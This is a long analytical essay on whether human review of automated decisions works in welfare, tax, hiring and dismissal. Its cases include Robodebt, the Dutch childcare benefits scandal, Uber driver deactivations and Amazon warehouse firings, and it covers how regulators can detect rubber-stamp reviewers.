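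The Royal Commission that investigated the Robodebt scheme found that officials had planned to keep people away from staff because the savings depended on it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the Commission's overview, reports that officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on income averaging.

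Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The Commission describes reports of suicide and families struggling to eat and pay bills. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, and the government's total cost is more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

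Bringing officers back to Robodebt without restoring the old standard of evidence would have left much of the problem in place, although the scheme is often cited as proof that a person should check every automated decision. The department removed the officers and, at the same time, began to treat an averaged income as enough evidence for a debt. A manual version that ran in 2015 made only the change in evidence. Officers handled the cases, but could still rely on the tax data to raise a debt when someone did not respond, and in that year's pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts this manual programme as part of the Robodebt scheme.

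Mandatory human review probably would have limited the damage from Robodebt. Officers who could investigate 20,000 cases a year could not have raised hundreds of thousands of false debts. Automation saved money but also removed that limit, which made the scheme dangerous. Huq argues that requiring a human makes it more expensive for the state to use its powers. That fits Robodebt better than the idea that a human would have spotted each mistake.

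### Reviewers who were right and made no difference

People could also request a review of a Robodebt decision. Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled debts because averaged income could not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those people's cases but kept using averages for everyone else. It did not appeal the tribunal's decisions, although an appeal might have led to a ruling that bound it. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers rarely learned of them.

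These reviews should have deterred bad decisions, because an independent tribunal with the power to cancel debts repeatedly rejected the method on which the scheme depended. The department could ignore these rulings because losing a few cases cost little compared with the savings it expected. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court and the government's senior lawyer had advised that the method was unsound.

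Outside oversight of the whole system did not work much better at first. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation criticised the letters, the website and the burden on claimants. But Meers and colleagues say the office was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had. The department had helped to shape the Ombudsman's report, and ministers then used it to defend the scheme. Green would rely much less on individual reviewers and more on scrutinising systems before agencies adopt them. Robodebt shows that such scrutiny can fail if the agency controls the information that overseers receive.

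IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Yet none of the Commission's 57 recommendations requires a person to decide every case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. The Commission seems to have wanted staff to talk to people and outsiders to be able to check the method.

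Australia has been slow to act on this, according to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), which describes automated decisions that reviewers cannot change. Even the tribunal can only order a new assessment, and the system then decides again. Sterz and colleagues would say that such a reviewer lacks causal power.

### The Dutch officials who saw a score without a reason

The Dutch tax authority included human review from the start. It used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate, and passed high-scoring ones to a civil servant for manual review. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the civil servant received no information about why the score was high.

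A reviewer who wasn't told why the model had flagged a family had to guess what to look for. If she knew that the childcare hours seemed too high for the parents' working hours, she could ask for a timetable. The model also used nationality as a risk factor. When it flagged a family because the mother was not Dutch, the file contained nothing to check, but a reviewer who knew the reason might have objected. The tax authority withheld the reasons, which made it hard for reviewers to notice that the scores were discriminatory.

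The model also adjusted itself based on experience. Amnesty International describes the result as a discriminatory loop, in which the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. A reviewer can make such a loop worse even if she is not prejudiced. When she finds small errors in the files she examines, the system associates similar files with errors and sends her more of them, while the same errors in files she never sees go undetected.

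Most of the harm came after selection. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* describes how officials investigated parents, suspended their benefits and could impose heavy fines. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and some lost their homes. Dutch officials also commonly demanded the whole year's allowance back over a minor mistake. So a reviewer who correctly found that a form lacked a signature might still ruin a family, because the rules were so harsh.

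### Poland: a profile that staff could change

Poland gave its job-centre counsellors clearer authority to change automated decisions. From 2014, job centres put each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. A computer assigned the profile based on the person's record and interview answers. The third profile, for people thought to be furthest from finding work, gave access to very little help. Counsellors could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

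Such a low rate need not mean negligence, since nobody could say what a person's "true" profile was. The staff who overrode the Catalan prison system in 3.2 per cent of cases were at least reviewing predictions that later events could prove wrong. But the Polish rate is more worrying because the profiles depended on judgement, and one would expect an experienced counsellor who had just met the person to disagree more than once in 170 cases. Poland abandoned the profiles in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the way the government had set the rules for them.

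### Britain's compulsory second look

Since 2013, people in Britain have had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider most benefit decisions before they can appeal. Another official in the same department does this review, called *mandatory reconsideration*. If the decision stands, the claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal, which can hear them speak and take new evidence.

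In 2017 the DWP disclosed, in response to a freedom-of-information request, that one of its performance measures was to uphold 80 per cent of original decisions at mandatory reconsideration. Its officials upheld 87.5 per cent in the year to March 2017, changing about one decision in eight. In the same period, tribunals found for the claimant in more than six of every ten hearings about Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for working-age adults.

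The measure, which the department later dropped, seems unsuitable. If a new assessment form made half of the original decisions wrong, officials who corrected every error would miss the target badly. A reviewer who knows the target also has a reason to uphold a colleague's decision before reading the file.

The gap between the one in eight decisions changed at reconsideration and the six in ten changed at the tribunal exaggerates how bad the first reviewers were. The two figures cover different mixtures of benefits. The tribunal also hears only from people who lost at reconsideration and then appealed, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Suppose 1,000 people ask for reconsideration, officials change 125 decisions, and 300 of the remaining 875 people appeal. If the tribunal finds for 60 per cent of those 300, it changes 180 decisions, about a fifth of the 875 that officials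 left unchanged.

We don't know whether the DWP was right about the 575 people who gave up without appealing. If it was right about all of them, its reviewers missed 180 wrong decisions out of 875, or about 21 per cent. If their cases were as good as those of the people who appealed, the reviewers missed 525. We can't tell which is true from the tribunal's success rate alone. But even if the DWP was right about all 575, its reviewers found only 125 of the 305 decisions that either they or the tribunal changed, about 41 per cent.

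Some of the 180 cases will have been decided by things the claimant first said at the hearing, which the official could not have known from the papers. This only partly excuses the official, who could have telephoned. The 180 cases also suggest why a compulsory first review can leave people worse off than a direct right of appeal. Someone who is ill and has already lost twice may reasonably conclude that a third attempt is pointless, even though it is the first with good odds.

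### Fraud models and the promise of a human decision

Newer fraud models usually select people to investigate, and staff decide whether they committed fraud. Rotterdam used one on people already receiving welfare. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, tested that model with invented profiles. It found that scores rose as it gave a profile more characteristics of a struggling mother, or of a migrant man in a crowded, ethnically mixed neighbourhood. Youth and weak Dutch language skills raised scores further.

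Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check, a model meant to flag new welfare applications that needed a closer look, and it consulted experts and tested for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers adjusted its training data. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that when the city ran a live pilot in 2023, it found bias in the other direction, with Dutch nationals and women now wrongly flagged more often. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did without being better at finding the applications that needed investigating, and the city dropped it.

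The pilot protected people because the city measured the flags directly and was prepared to stop. A promise that caseworkers would make the final decision would not have revealed either problem, even though it would have been true throughout. In May 2026, a Dutch commission went further and urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

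Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that an internal analysis, released to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected. The department responded that a person always makes the final decision on whether to pay. That may prevent some wrongful refusals, but it does nothing about the disparities in who gets investigated, because the model selects requests before an official sees them.

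### Clearing someone takes something from them too

An investigation can reach the right answer and still cause an innocent person a good deal of trouble. About two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that a DWP system marked as high risk over three years turned out to be correct, according to official figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch in 2024. More than 200,000 households had been checked unnecessarily. An audit of final decisions could count all of these cases as successes for human review, because the reviewers recognised that the flags were wrong.

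The error formula would also count them as successes. Reviewers who cleared every honest claimant and caught every fraudulent one would have a perfect score, even if the system sent them twice as many honest people as dishonest ones. A measure of harm would have to include the burden of each investigation, which depends mostly on what the agency does in the meantime. A claimant who has to send in two payslips loses an evening. A Dutch parent whose childcare money stopped while an official looked into her file could lose her job because she had nobody to look after the children. Australians who disproved a false debt had often spent weeks asking former employers for old payslips.

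A reviewer can reduce this burden only by checking the file before the agency contacts anyone, as officers did in Australia's old system. If the review comes later, the protection has to come from rules about what happens during it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended, for example, that the agency should not start or continue to recover a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it.

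## Human review in hiring, discipline and dismissal

A reviewer can check an automated decision to dismiss a worker against the worker's past results, the worker's own account and what colleagues say. Reviewers of job applications have less evidence, because they know little about the applicants beyond their CVs and may never see the applicants whom the software rejected.

### Applicants whom no reviewer sees

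In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people apply for one job and the software passes 50 of them to a recruiter. A hundred of the applicants could do the job well, but only 30 of them are among the 50. The recruiter can reject the 20 weak candidates on her list, but she can't help the 70 good ones who aren't on it, however carefully she reads. To find them, she would have to read the other 950 applications, which would take more than 47 hours at three minutes each.

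The employer has little reason to pay for those hours, because it needs one good candidate and already has 30. A bank that wrongly refuses a customer at least loses the profit on a loan. Employers know that they lose qualified people in this way. In a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, 88 per cent agreed that screening excludes such people because their CVs don't match the job description exactly, according to Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*

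Software that only ranks applicants can have the same effect. If a recruiter stops reading after the first page, applicants on later pages are passed over without anyone formally rejecting them.

### Recruiters who could search beyond the list

Some of the best evidence from real recruiting comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which finds candidates for employers. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs, with names, photos and genders hidden. Since 2023, software has also offered them 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy, which they can check or ignore. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared how men and women fared across 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. (Kaya works for Jobindex.)

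The ratio is a woman's chance of making the list divided by a man's. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.70 means women were 70 per cent as likely as men to make the list.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The software alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.85 |
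| – candidates they took from the software's list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they then found by searching | 0.88 |

In the Danish results, recruiters chose a more balanced group than the software did, even when they picked from its list. The group they later found themselves was the most balanced. Recruiters who receive only a shortlist can't look for other candidates, so these results are better evidence for letting people search the whole pool than for making them approve the software's selections.

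The comparison between the software and the recruiters is fairly solid. On the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 and the recruiters' final choices had a ratio of 0.85. It is less clear whether seeing the recommendations made recruiters fairer than they would have been without them. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look, partly based on the industry and how difficult the search seemed, so the gap between 0.81 without the list and 0.85 with it may reflect different kinds of job.

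The ratios also compare the people selected with everyone in the database, qualified or not. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, fewer women would make the lists even if nobody discriminated. Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by looking within 87 occupational categories, and men still had a better chance of being selected in 85 per cent of them. They had to infer many people's gender from first names. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers eventually hired, so the study shows only who got a message about a job.

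Two smaller findings bear on how to organise a review. The ratio rose from 0.73 among candidates whose entries recruiters only saw, to 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened, to 0.85 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that closer attention makes choices fairer, but they did not test this by varying how much time recruiters had. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7 per cent of the variation in the ratio, perhaps because all the recruiters used the same search tool. This finding gives little support to Huq's worry that human discretion makes results depend on who decides, as with American judges.

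### Following a biased recommendation

In an American experiment, people copied the software's bias instead of reducing it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people complete a total of 1,526 rounds of a hiring task. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers signalled race through names and student societies, and made the competing CVs about equally good. In most rounds, a simulated AI also recommended candidates. Some versions of the AI treated the racial groups equally, while others moderately or completely favoured either White candidates or those from another group.

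Participants chose White and other candidates at similar rates when they saw no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. HR Dive reports that those who saw the most biased recommendations made choices that were slightly less biased than the AI's.

This result is less damning than it sounds because the CVs were about equally good, so a participant who followed the AI wasn't knowingly passing over a better candidate. Each participant also saw only four rounds. The pattern would have been obvious across several hundred of the AI's recommendations, but a person with a single list can't easily tell a biased system from an ordinary run of results. Reviewers who see one vacancy at a time have the same difficulty.

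Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status, were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. That is a useful effect for a short exercise, but it would not offset a strongly biased system. The experiment was also limited because the choices were hypothetical and all the candidates were men.

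The Danish recruiters did this work for a living, couldn't see names, and could look for candidates elsewhere. Any of these could explain why they did better. The two studies also measured different kinds of bias, so we can't tell from comparing them which differences mattered.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Letting managers see every applicant doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw every applicant's rating and could still hire whomever they preferred.

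After a workplace introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer. That mattered to these companies because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first few weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. Workers hired by the managers who made the most exceptions left sooner. Some companies also recorded output per hour, and there was no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made the most should have found the best workers.

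The study wasn't an experiment, and its data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined the job would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The researchers adjusted for differences between workplaces and groups of applicants, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The result suggests that the managers who overruled the test most often were acting partly on bias or error. It doesn't mean that every exception was a mistake, or that the companies should have banned all exceptions.

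Length of stay is also the employer's measure of success. An applicant with a red rating would presumably rather have the job for three months than not at all. But when there is one vacancy, making an exception for her takes the job from someone else, whereas the loan officer who corrects the nurse's credit file takes nothing from the next applicant. In hiring, an override based on no real information mostly changes which applicant is harmed by the mistake.

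### What job applicants want

Job seekers nevertheless care a great deal about having a person involved. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 of them in the United States eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The researchers varied six features at random, including the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent). The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that someone chose a system.

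| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, a person decides (instead of AI alone) | 28.7 |
| AI screens first, a person decides among those who pass (instead of AI alone) | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human assessment from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |

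Putting a person in charge was therefore worth about as much to these job seekers as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds.

The experiment also tested whether people value a review only because it can correct mistakes, in which case they should value it more when the system makes more of them. The value they placed on a re-review, a human option and an audit stayed nearly constant as wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent, with any change inside a 5-point limit that Wang and colleagues had set in advance. The value of human decision-making fell from 28.5 points at the lowest error rate to 23.9 at the highest, but the researchers give that fall little weight because it depended on the statistical method.

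These results support the view that people want to be heard for reasons other than winning. They also weaken Huq's suggestion that people may prefer a machine, although Huq was writing about the state's treatment of people such as benefits claimants. Other explanations are possible. For example, participants may have doubted that a company with such a bad system would run a good re-review, and so put no extra value on it.

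The experiment can't show whether a review improves anyone's chances. Participants made hypothetical choices, never learned how good the reviewers were, and didn't have to write an appeal.

Participants' answers suggest that applicants may not notice whether a review could help them. A recruiter can see the applications the AI would have rejected if it only makes suggestions, but not if it screens applications first. Participants preferred the arrangement with suggestions by only 3 points, and that margin did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. An employer could therefore gain most of the goodwill by having a recruiter review only the applications that pass the AI's screening.

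### New York City's audit law

*BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, explains that New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion without a published, independent bias audit. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, also requires employers to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues point out that the city's rules don't require employers to provide one.

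The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" people's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its score is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. An employer can therefore argue that it needs no audit because its recruiters also read CVs and hold interviews, the score is one of several factors, and a person keeps the discretion. Many employers could make this argument. In a 2024 survey that Wilson and colleagues cite, only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review.

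For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have ignored the rules, but some may not have used such software, and some may have decided that their recruiters' discretion put them outside the law. Employers don't have to explain why they haven't published an audit, so nobody knows how many relied on that last argument. Nearly all the published audits reported results better than a common threshold for suspecting discrimination, which is what one would expect if employers with worse results found a reason not to publish.

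If employers did use this route, it helped applicants less than avoidance helped borrowers in Chicago, because an employer can avoid an audit by describing its software as advice, without changing it. The employer may sincerely believe that description, but many participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed the AI even though they were free to ignore it.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

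Uber's drivers are not conventional employees in most countries, but losing access to the app stops their income from it, as a dismissal would. Between 2018 and 2022, the company's software suspended European drivers whom it flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The Dutch data protection authority says that low customer ratings could also lead to an automatic suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal.

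The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of drivers who eventually numbered 171. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority had fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million for transferring data outside the European Union before it ruled on the deactivations.

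That ruling came in August 2026, with a fine of €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, and had told them too little about this. The fine is the second largest so far under the GDPR, and Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that it is about 46 per cent of the legal maximum.

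Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. The company calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years, other reasons for deactivation, and temporary suspensions. The Dutch authority has not published the total number of drivers affected.

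Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). According to the EDPB, the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

A brief suspension can still be serious for someone who pays the rent from this week's fares. A reviewer who looked at the case before the suspension could have asked about the detour and learned that the usual road was closed. The software had data on the route but not the reason for it, much like the Amazon app that penalised drivers for traffic jams. Prior review would also have let dishonest drivers carry on a little longer, but that is a fairly modest drawback when the suspicion concerns an inflated fare.

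Article 22 can apply to an automated decision even if it was correct, so the authority did not have to show that the software was wrong about anybody. It is therefore unclear from the case how many drivers would have kept their accounts if a person had reviewed the decisions. The fine gives other platforms a strong reason to involve a person, but it does much less for the drivers who complained, since none of the money goes to them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

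### A warehouse dismissal under California's law

In 2018 an Amazon lawyer told the US labour relations board that the system at its Baltimore warehouse generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon later said supervisors could override it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, says Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers there for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, out of a staff of about 2,500. The system also tracked "time off task", the time a worker's scanner was idle.

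California's SB 947 will require somebody to corroborate a system's output before a dismissal that relies primarily on it, so an unused power to override will not be enough. Invented figures for the worker with the faulty scanner can help test this requirement. She picks 102 items an hour, but her scanner misses a third of them and records 68. The target is 90, so the system recommends dismissing her.

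A reviewer who checks only the scan log will find 68 items an hour and confirm the output. If she looks outside the system, she has a good chance of finding the fault. Stock records show that 816 items left the worker's shelves during an eight-hour shift, while the log shows only 544. A colleague who uses the same scanner at night says it often beeps without recording anything. The reviewer should conclude that the output is inaccurate, and the employer may not use it.

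The same 68 could have other causes, however, and some of them are harder to discover.

| What really happened | What the scan log shows | Where the reviewer could find out | Must the employer drop the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner missed a third of the items | A low count | Stock records, colleagues who used the scanner | Yes, because it is inaccurate |
| Her supervisor had her train a new colleague for a third of each shift | Long gaps without a reason | The supervisor or the trainee | Yes, if the reviewer finds it incomplete or misleading |
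| She handles heavy boxes, but the target assumes light ones | A low count | Figures for others who do the same work | Arguably, because a correct count can still mislead |
| A knee injury that she has not reported slows her down | A low count | Only the worker herself | Probably not, because the count is right |

The injured worker would have the most to gain from a conversation, because her employer might owe her lighter duties under disability law. But the act doesn't require anyone to speak to her. Its duty to corroborate concerns whether the system's output is right, and in her case it is. A reviewer would also need the results for the whole warehouse, not just one file, to tell whether the system flags older or pregnant workers unusually often.

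An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which automated systems were used in decisions about them, whereas SB 947 requires a notice only afterwards. Advance notice would also have helped with the scanner, because a worker who knew she could lose her job over missing scans would have a good reason to report the problem in the first week.

A proper investigation need not take much staff time. If each one took three hours, the 300 or so dismissals in Baltimore would have required about 65 hours a month, less than half the working time of one of the site's 2,500 full-time employees. That is not much more than the 47 hours the recruiter would need to read the rejected applications for a single vacancy. The total would be higher in California because the act also covers discipline, and warnings are presumably more common than dismissals.

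## How a review becomes a rubber stamp and how regulators try to tell

Even a diligent reviewer can become a rubber stamp if her employer gives her a heavy workload, a badly chosen target or a screen that shows only the score. Outsiders struggle to detect this from the case file alone.

### Seventy-two seconds a case

Suppose a reviewer has 400 cases to finish in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each case if she never takes a break, or 63 seconds if lunch and meetings take an hour.

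With an average of 72 seconds per case, she can still check some cases carefully. If 380 of the cases are simple and take 40 seconds each, she has about 11 minutes for each of the other 20, which is enough to compare the nurse's old debt with her bank statements. But she has to know which 20 need the extra time, and the nurse's file looks simple, with a low score and an unpaid debt that seems to explain it. Spending ten minutes on each of the 400 cases would take more than eight reviewers.

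The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sets no minimum time for a review in its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), because the time needed depends on the decision. It suggests going through the process several times with a reviewer to find out how long a case takes.

A similar workload came to light in American courts around 2010. In many states, a lender foreclosing on a home had to file a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the borrower's debt. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which leaves roughly a minute for each, and that he did not read every paragraph of what he signed. The press called the practice "robo-signing". Lenders argued that most borrowers had fallen behind, which may well be true, but the courts relied on those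 statements to catch the exceptions. In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company records, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off the resulting refusals in batches.

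Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software sped up payment for routine claims and, because the check came after treatment, nobody was denied care. Patients could still end up with the bill. If the list was right, a doctor may have had little to add when a claim simply didn't match it, but in that case the doctor's signature protected Cigna more than the patient.

### Reasons to agree

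Some employers reward agreement directly, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions did with its target of upholding 80 per cent of decisions at reconsideration. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A speed target can have the same effect. If the reviewer with 400 cases can approve an output with one click but needs ten minutes to write up an override, five overrides will put her about 37 cases behind.

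Overriding can also be personally risky. The Polish job-centre counsellors who changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles had a handbook stating that the system recorded every change. According to research that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites, one adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". Counsellors who left a wrong profile alone ran no such risk, so the low figure looks more like a sign of fear than of satisfaction with the software. Regulators need records of overrides to detect rubber-stamping, but collecting them may discourage overrides. Asking reviewers to explain a sample of their approvals as well would at least make the risks of approving and overriding more similar.

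A reviewer may also lack the information needed to disagree. A warehouse system might flag someone as an underperformer for clocking in late, when the manager's diary shows that the worker had a dentist appointment. Without the diary, the manager would know only that the worker was late. A risk score of 0.5 with no explanation is even harder to dispute. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that people find it difficult to defend an impression against a number. A recruiter who doubts a candidate's leadership after an interview may start to doubt her own judgment if software has rated that leadership at nine.

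Even a reviewer with time, evidence and a supportive manager may lose concentration after a long run of correct outputs. A reviewer who checks 400 cases a day will see an average of four mistakes a day if 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, but only one every two and a half days if 0.1 per cent are wrong. She learns, correctly, that checking almost never finds a mistake. Training can warn her about this, but mistakes will still be just as rare.

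### Three reviewers with the same override rate

The easiest thing for a regulator to count is how often reviewers depart from the system. In the earlier notation, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and *c* and *f* are the shares of wrong and correct outputs that reviewers reverse, the override rate is

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Very different reviews can produce the same reversal rate. In each row of this invented example, reviewers reverse 200 of 10,000 outputs, or 2 per cent.

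| System and reviewer | Wrong outputs | Mistakes corrected | Correct outputs reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, attentive reviewer | 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 2,000 | 160 | 40 | 1,880 |
| Fairly accurate system, reviewer who overrides at random | 500 | 10 | 190 | 680 |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments*, about the state's law, argues that someone who frequently agrees with a system can still be exercising independent judgement. The attentive reviewer in the table does this, but the inattentive one agrees just as often, so a regulator who has only the override rate can't tell them apart. A high override rate is no more reassuring. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* warns that a system needing frequent correction is deficient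 and should not be used until it is fixed.

If a regulator demanded a minimum override rate, more reviewers would probably override at random. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens more sensibly treats the rate as a starting point for investigation. The rate is much more useful alongside an independent estimate of the system's errors. If an audit finds that 5 per cent of outputs are wrong and reviewers reverse only 0.5 per cent of all outputs, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors.

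### Time, appeals, second readers and planted errors

A very short time per case can prove that no real review took place, since nobody can study a patient's records in 1.2 seconds. A longer time doesn't prove that one did, because the reviewer may have left the file open for ten minutes while doing something else. Regulators can learn more from how much the times vary than from the average. Someone who is really reading will usually take longer over complicated files, so a reviewer who spends about 70 seconds on every one of 400 files deserves a closer look.

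Reversals on appeal come from someone more independent and concern real cases. Michigan's appeal judges upheld only 8 per cent of the agency's misrepresentation findings, an early sign that something was badly wrong. But appealed cases are a selective sample, as Britain's tribunal figures showed, and a low number of reversals may mean only that confusing refusal letters kept people from appealing.

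A deployer can instead give some files to a second reviewer. The EDPS recommends this for decisions that seriously affect someone, and suggests recording how often the two reviewers agree. The agreement rate can mislead, because most outputs are usually right, so reviewers will often agree. Two reviewers who each reverse 5 per cent of outputs at random will agree on 90.5 per cent of cases, and two who approve everything will agree on all of them.

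The comparison is more useful if the second reviewer sees neither the system's output nor the first decision. Suppose the first reviewers departed from the output in 2 of 200 files, while a second group, reviewing the same files without seeing it, reached a different decision from the system in 24. The first group may have been following the output, or the second may have made mistakes that the output would have prevented, like the underwriters whose car loans failed more often than the software's. Someone would have to investigate the disputed files to find out, but there are few enough to make that manageable.

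Planting mistakes is the most direct way to measure *c*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. Airport scanners sometimes test security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compares the method to mystery shopping. If 1 per cent of the 400 daily cases are planted, a reviewer will see 50 planted cases in about two and a half weeks of work. If she catches 30, her detection rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish her from a colleague who catches five.

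Planted errors have limits too. They don't measure *f* unless the tester also plants correct outputs that look suspicious. A careless tester could plant mistakes that are much easier to spot than real ones, and a deployer could do so on purpose. The tester also has to recognise the kind of mistake that matters. Michigan's unemployment agency accepted averaged wages as proof of an overpayment, so it would have been very unlikely to test whether investigators rejected them. The tester must also use fictional files or remove the planted ones from the queue in time, so that nobody loses a benefit because of a test.

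### What European regulators ask for

European data protection authorities have long rejected sham reviews in principle. Their joint guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes, require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must be competent and consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, deployers should also write a data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks to the people whose data they use, and record in it how far humans take part in the decisions and at what stage.

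A regulator who looked only at that assessment could easily mistake a formality for a real review. A bank can write the assessment before the first application arrives, and it describes the review the bank intends to carry out. The officer with 400 files may do something quite different. The Court of Justice came closer to testing practice in the SCHUFA case, when it considered how strongly lenders actually drew on the score.

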